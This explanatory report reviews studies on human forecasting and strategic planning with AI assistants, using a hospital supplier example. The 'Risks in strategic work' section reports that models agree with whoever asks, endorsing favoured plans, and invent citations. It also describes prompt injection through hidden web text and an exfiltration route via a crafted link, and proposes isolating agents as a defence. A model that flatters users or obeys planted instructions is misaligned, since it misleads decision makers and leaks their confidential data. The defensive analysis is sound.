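The best-known trial of people forecasting with a model, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. In the trial, 991 people recruited online answered six questions on 21 November 2023 about the end of that year, such as how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

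People who used the good assistant had 24% lower average error than the control group, and those who used the deliberately biased one had 28% lower. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. This is surprising because the biased assistant's own forecasts were less accurate on all six questions. When asked directly for the number of migrants, it gave almost six times the true figure.

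A likely explanation is that both assistants gave people a rough sense of scale. Few members of the public know how many commercial flights operate in a day, and extreme guesses were such a problem that the researchers departed from their registered plan to trim them in every group. If this explanation is right, the trial shows that a model helps people who know little about the subject, but not that it would help an experienced analyst. The control group also had some help, and the trial asked only six questions, which is few regardless of the number of participants.

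A newer trial found the opposite effect. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a chart of the recent price, made a forecast, and then revised it after either discussing it with peers or consulting ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

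All the forecasts were for one share, Nvidia's, so a jump in its price would have made the optimistic forecasts look accurate. The change in optimism is therefore better evidence than the change in accuracy, and it is consistent with how models forecast on their own. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that models' forecasts extrapolate too much from recent price trends, are too optimistic and have ranges that are too narrow.

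Models have improved greatly since both trials. But an accurate model doesn't guarantee an accurate team, because people can ignore good advice or make it worse. In the Kickstarter test, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* found that teams of people and models did no better than the best model alone.

### Perceived and measured quality

Scenario work has no quick outcome to score, so many studies ask participants how well it went. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, ran four-hour scenario workshops with 32 managers in three Taiwanese firms. Ten managers used whiteboards and sticky notes, and 22 used a tool built on Google's Gemini. On a questionnaire, the managers with the tool rated the workshop a better use of their time than the other group did (4.41 against 3.40). They also rated the quality of their decisions higher, but nobody else assessed those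 decisions.

Wu also reports that managers with the tool were significantly more satisfied with the insights (p = 0.040), but the published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.10, which is not usually considered significant. The two AI workshops listed an average of 25.5 drivers, and the one other workshop listed 14. With so few workshops, a talkative group or a good facilitator could account for the gap.

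Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, had experts do the rating. In September 2023, 252 professionals in four equal groups spent up to 90 minutes proposing new versions of a vacuum cleaner. Three of the groups first had to imagine the company's next ten years, and two of these could use ChatGPT for that part only. Three experts then scored the proposals for business potential, originality and feasibility:

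| Preparation | Average score (3 to 9) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.10 |
| Imagining the future without AI | 6.25 |
| The same, with 5 to 15 exchanges with ChatGPT | 7.20 |
| The same, with 16 or more exchanges | 5.35 |

Heavy use of ChatGPT removed most of the benefit of thinking about the future. Cristofaro and colleagues attribute this to lower mental engagement, but they measured engagement only as minutes spent on the task, which is a poor measure of thought. Moderate users took 61 minutes on average, heavy users 45 and people without ChatGPT 34.

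The heavy users were also required to complete at least 16 exchanges, so some may have been filling a quota. The cut-off was chosen by looking at a plot of results from an 18-person pilot. Some of the published statistics can't be right either. For example, an F-value of 8.22 is reported with a p-value of 0.451, but in a sample of this size the p-value would be below 0.01. The gaps between the averages are big enough that the pattern is probably real, but they don't justify a rule of stopping after 15 prompts.

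The most careful of these studies measured people's thinking and their accuracy separately. Kanis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, showed 348 people with business strategy experience two Kickstarter videos, one for a water filter bottle that later succeeded and one for a charging gadget that failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each product and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot, and some had only three minutes per product.

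Among people without a time limit, the chatbot raised the number of categories they considered, such as costs or competition, from 4.1 to 9.4. Those with the chatbot wrote fewer points in each category, felt more overloaded and less ownership of their lists, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves. Yet 66% of them picked the bottle, against 62% of those without it. Under time pressure, the figures were 65% and 54%. Neither difference was significant.

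The chatbot may still have helped with prediction. Across both time conditions, its users were right about 8 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +18. Everyone also judged the same two products, so the result could easily differ with another pair. The study does show that a longer and broader list is poor evidence of better foresight, so the hospital's planners could double their list of drivers and still choose the wrong option.

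### Accepting wrong answers

In an experiment by Shaw and Nave that Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes, participants solved short reasoning puzzles, and some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers call uncritical acceptance of the chatbot's answers "cognitive surrender".

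On those figures, consulting the chatbot improves average accuracy as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Current models are right far more often than that on ordinary puzzles, so relying on them can be sensible. But people don't notice when the model is wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a study in which researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. When people could use it, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and their confidence roughly doubled.

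The design of the tool may matter too. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites a 2026 study in which using a structured "copilot" rather than a general chatbot affected whether people examined the advice or passively delegated the task. A hospital that gives its planners a general chatbot may therefore influence whether they examine its advice, probably without realising it.

### Risks in strategic work

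Wrong answers are harder to spot in strategic analysis than in puzzles, because the answer is usually prose about something that hasn't happened. A sentence such as "Lead times for sterile products are likely to double by 2029" sounds like a finding whether it is based on a study, a trade magazine's guess or no source at all.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking. If the hospital's director writes, "We think a second supplier is the answer. Please test this", the reply may raise a few manageable concerns and then endorse the plan. Some of the innovation managers who used ChatGPT for scenarios wanted this kind of endorsement. Asking a neutral question that lists both options works better, as does using a separate chat to ask only for the case against the favourite.

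A model can invent a source with a plausible author, journal and year. Giving the model search makes this less common, but it can still cite a real page that doesn't support its claim, which is harder to notice. A link can make readers less likely to check the claim, so a wrong citation may do more harm than no citation.

An agent that reads the web can also encounter text that somebody planted to manipulate it. A supplier could hide an instruction on its web page, in white text on a white background, telling AI systems to describe the company as reliable. This can work because models sometimes follow instructions in text they should only analyse. A hostile government can mislead an agent without hidden instructions, by publishing dozens of ordinary pages with the same false claim and waiting for a scan to collect them. Foresight and wargaming teams are attractive targets because their sources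 influence decisions years ahead.

Even if no document leaks, prompts alone can reveal confidential information about what an organisation fears and plans to do. If the hospital's agent searches for "insolvency" with a supplier's name forty times in a week, the search provider can infer that the hospital is worried about the supplier's finances, which the supplier would want to know. The Army War College instructors ran a similar risk when they switched to commercial products.

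The risk is greatest when an agent reads untrusted pages, has access to confidential files and can send messages or open links. Hidden text on a page could instruct it to put a contract price into a web address and open it, which would send the price out. The planners can have one agent read the web without access to the files, another work on the files without access to the web, and a person pass the findings between them. This is ordinary security practice, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

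### Rivals that use the same models

If ten hospitals in the region ask the same model for advice, all ten may sign contracts with the same competitor, which can't serve ten new customers at once when China restricts exports. Each hospital's decision looked sound on its own, but none of the analyses accounted for the other nine hospitals' decisions. Romasanta and colleagues found that leading models pick much the same strategies almost regardless of the company, which makes this scenario plausible.

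Switching to another company's model may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. All three leaned too far towards Yes. For three forecasters with equally large errors and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their averaged error, compared with that of one forecaster, is:

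(1 + 2*r*) / 3

Averaging removes only about 15% of the variance at a correlation of 0.77, but would remove 53% at 0.2, which Spiro gives as typical of people in a crowd.

Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise". That goes somewhat too far, because forecasters who share no bias can still have correlated errors. Two people who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction on every toss. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. A fairer benchmark would be the correlation between the models' errors and those of good human forecasters on the same questions. The models are also old, and they answered without search, which could have given them different evidence.

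Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to people on Metaculus. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the community's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but their movement towards the correct outcome explained this. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and it used forecasts from early 2023, when few people relied on models. The pattern of human errors already resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, perhaps because the models learned some of their biases from human writing.

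### Checks and the evidence for them

Having people write their own list before they see the model's is the check with the best experimental support, though that support is indirect. In the INSEAD trial, students who defined the problem themselves kept their focus and still got more ideas from the model later. At the hospital, the planners would ask the pharmacist, a nurse and a buyer to each spend half an hour answering "What has nearly gone wrong before?", and at least one of them would probably mention the factory.

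A second reviewer helps most when it has different information. Xu et al. describe research in which discussion between different models improved their forecasts, while discussion between copies of one model did not. Giving each model separate evidence also prevented herding and led to more substantial revisions. A weaker forecaster can add more than a strong one if its errors are different. The hospital's planners would therefore do better to give a second model the supply contracts and last year's delivery records, and have it write its own list of what could cause a shortage, than to ask it for comments on the finished report.

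A human reviewer needs the same independence. The executives who discussed Nvidia with peers had each made a forecast first, so they had their own views to contribute. A manager who has made no forecast and has little time to review a long, polished report will mostly correct minor errors such as spelling.

Combining repeated runs reduces noise. Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Evaluation Strategic Decisions*, had language models rank two sets of 60 business models and compared the results with experts' rankings. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but the combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. Combining runs is useful for ranking drivers or options, and repeating an adjudication can show which rulings are unstable. Repetition can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, and rankings that resemble the experts' can still be wrong.

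Scoring forecasts is the check with the clearest rationale, and some evidence suggests that feedback changes behaviour. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes another puzzle experiment, with 450 people. Half of them got a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others. It still accepted most of the faulty advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

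Planners rarely get instant feedback, but short-range questions can give them some within months. For each question, the hospital should record the team's probability before it sees the model's, the model's probability, and the probability the team finally adopts. After about fifty questions, the team can start to tell from the scores whether its adjustments make the model's forecasts better or worse. Many organisations can't tell this because they record only the final probability.

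None of these studies tested source tracing or assumption logs. Tracing means that somebody opens the source of every claim the decision depends on and finds the passage that supports it. It would catch the invented lead times but not the missing factory, because an omission has no citation. An assumption log can catch an omission if the planners start from the recommendation and ask what has to be true for it to work:

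| Assumption | Basis | Who checks | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second supplier would still deliver if the first could not | None; the model assumed it | Chief pharmacist | Before the board meets |
| A ban would affect both suppliers' ingredients less than one's | Two trade reports | Head of buying | Before signing |

The word "none" in the first row prompts somebody to go to the pharmacist. This takes an hour or two, so it seems worth doing without a trial.

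Researchers could test all of these checks in one experiment. They would give several dozen teams a model's list of drivers with one important driver secretly removed, assign the teams different checks, and count how many put the driver back before deciding. They should also count false alarms, because a team that questions everything could find the missing driver but take too long to reach a decision.

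### People without a model

A model's errors don't show that people would do better without it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) makes this point about policy. A randomised trial is the best way to learn what a programme does, but decision makers often have no trial to consult. A model's forecast is then useful if it beats the human forecast they would otherwise rely on. A hospital planning for the next decade is in the same position, since it can't run a trial of the future.

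Unaided people performed fairly poorly in some of these studies. The managers and investors in the Kickstarter test ranked projects far less accurately than the best models did. In the study by Kanis and colleagues, people who were in a hurry and had no chatbot picked the right product 54% of the time, barely better than chance. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reviews older research in which people gave different answers to identical questions, and in which hierarchy and office politics filtered the information that reached senior leaders. Shell's first scenarios also failed, for reasons unrelated to computers.

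However, the people in these comparisons were mostly unfamiliar with the problem and worked alone, without the discussion that Good Judgment calls essential to superforecasting. The pharmacist also knows something that no online recruit or model does. Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether teams make the same errors. Ten hospital teams working without a model would probably make more mistakes in total, but their mistakes would differ, and the teams would be less likely to all depend on the same supplier.

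The fair comparison is with the list the same hospital staff would actually have produced that week without the model. Last year's list, which the buying department wrote alone in an afternoon, may also have left out the factory.
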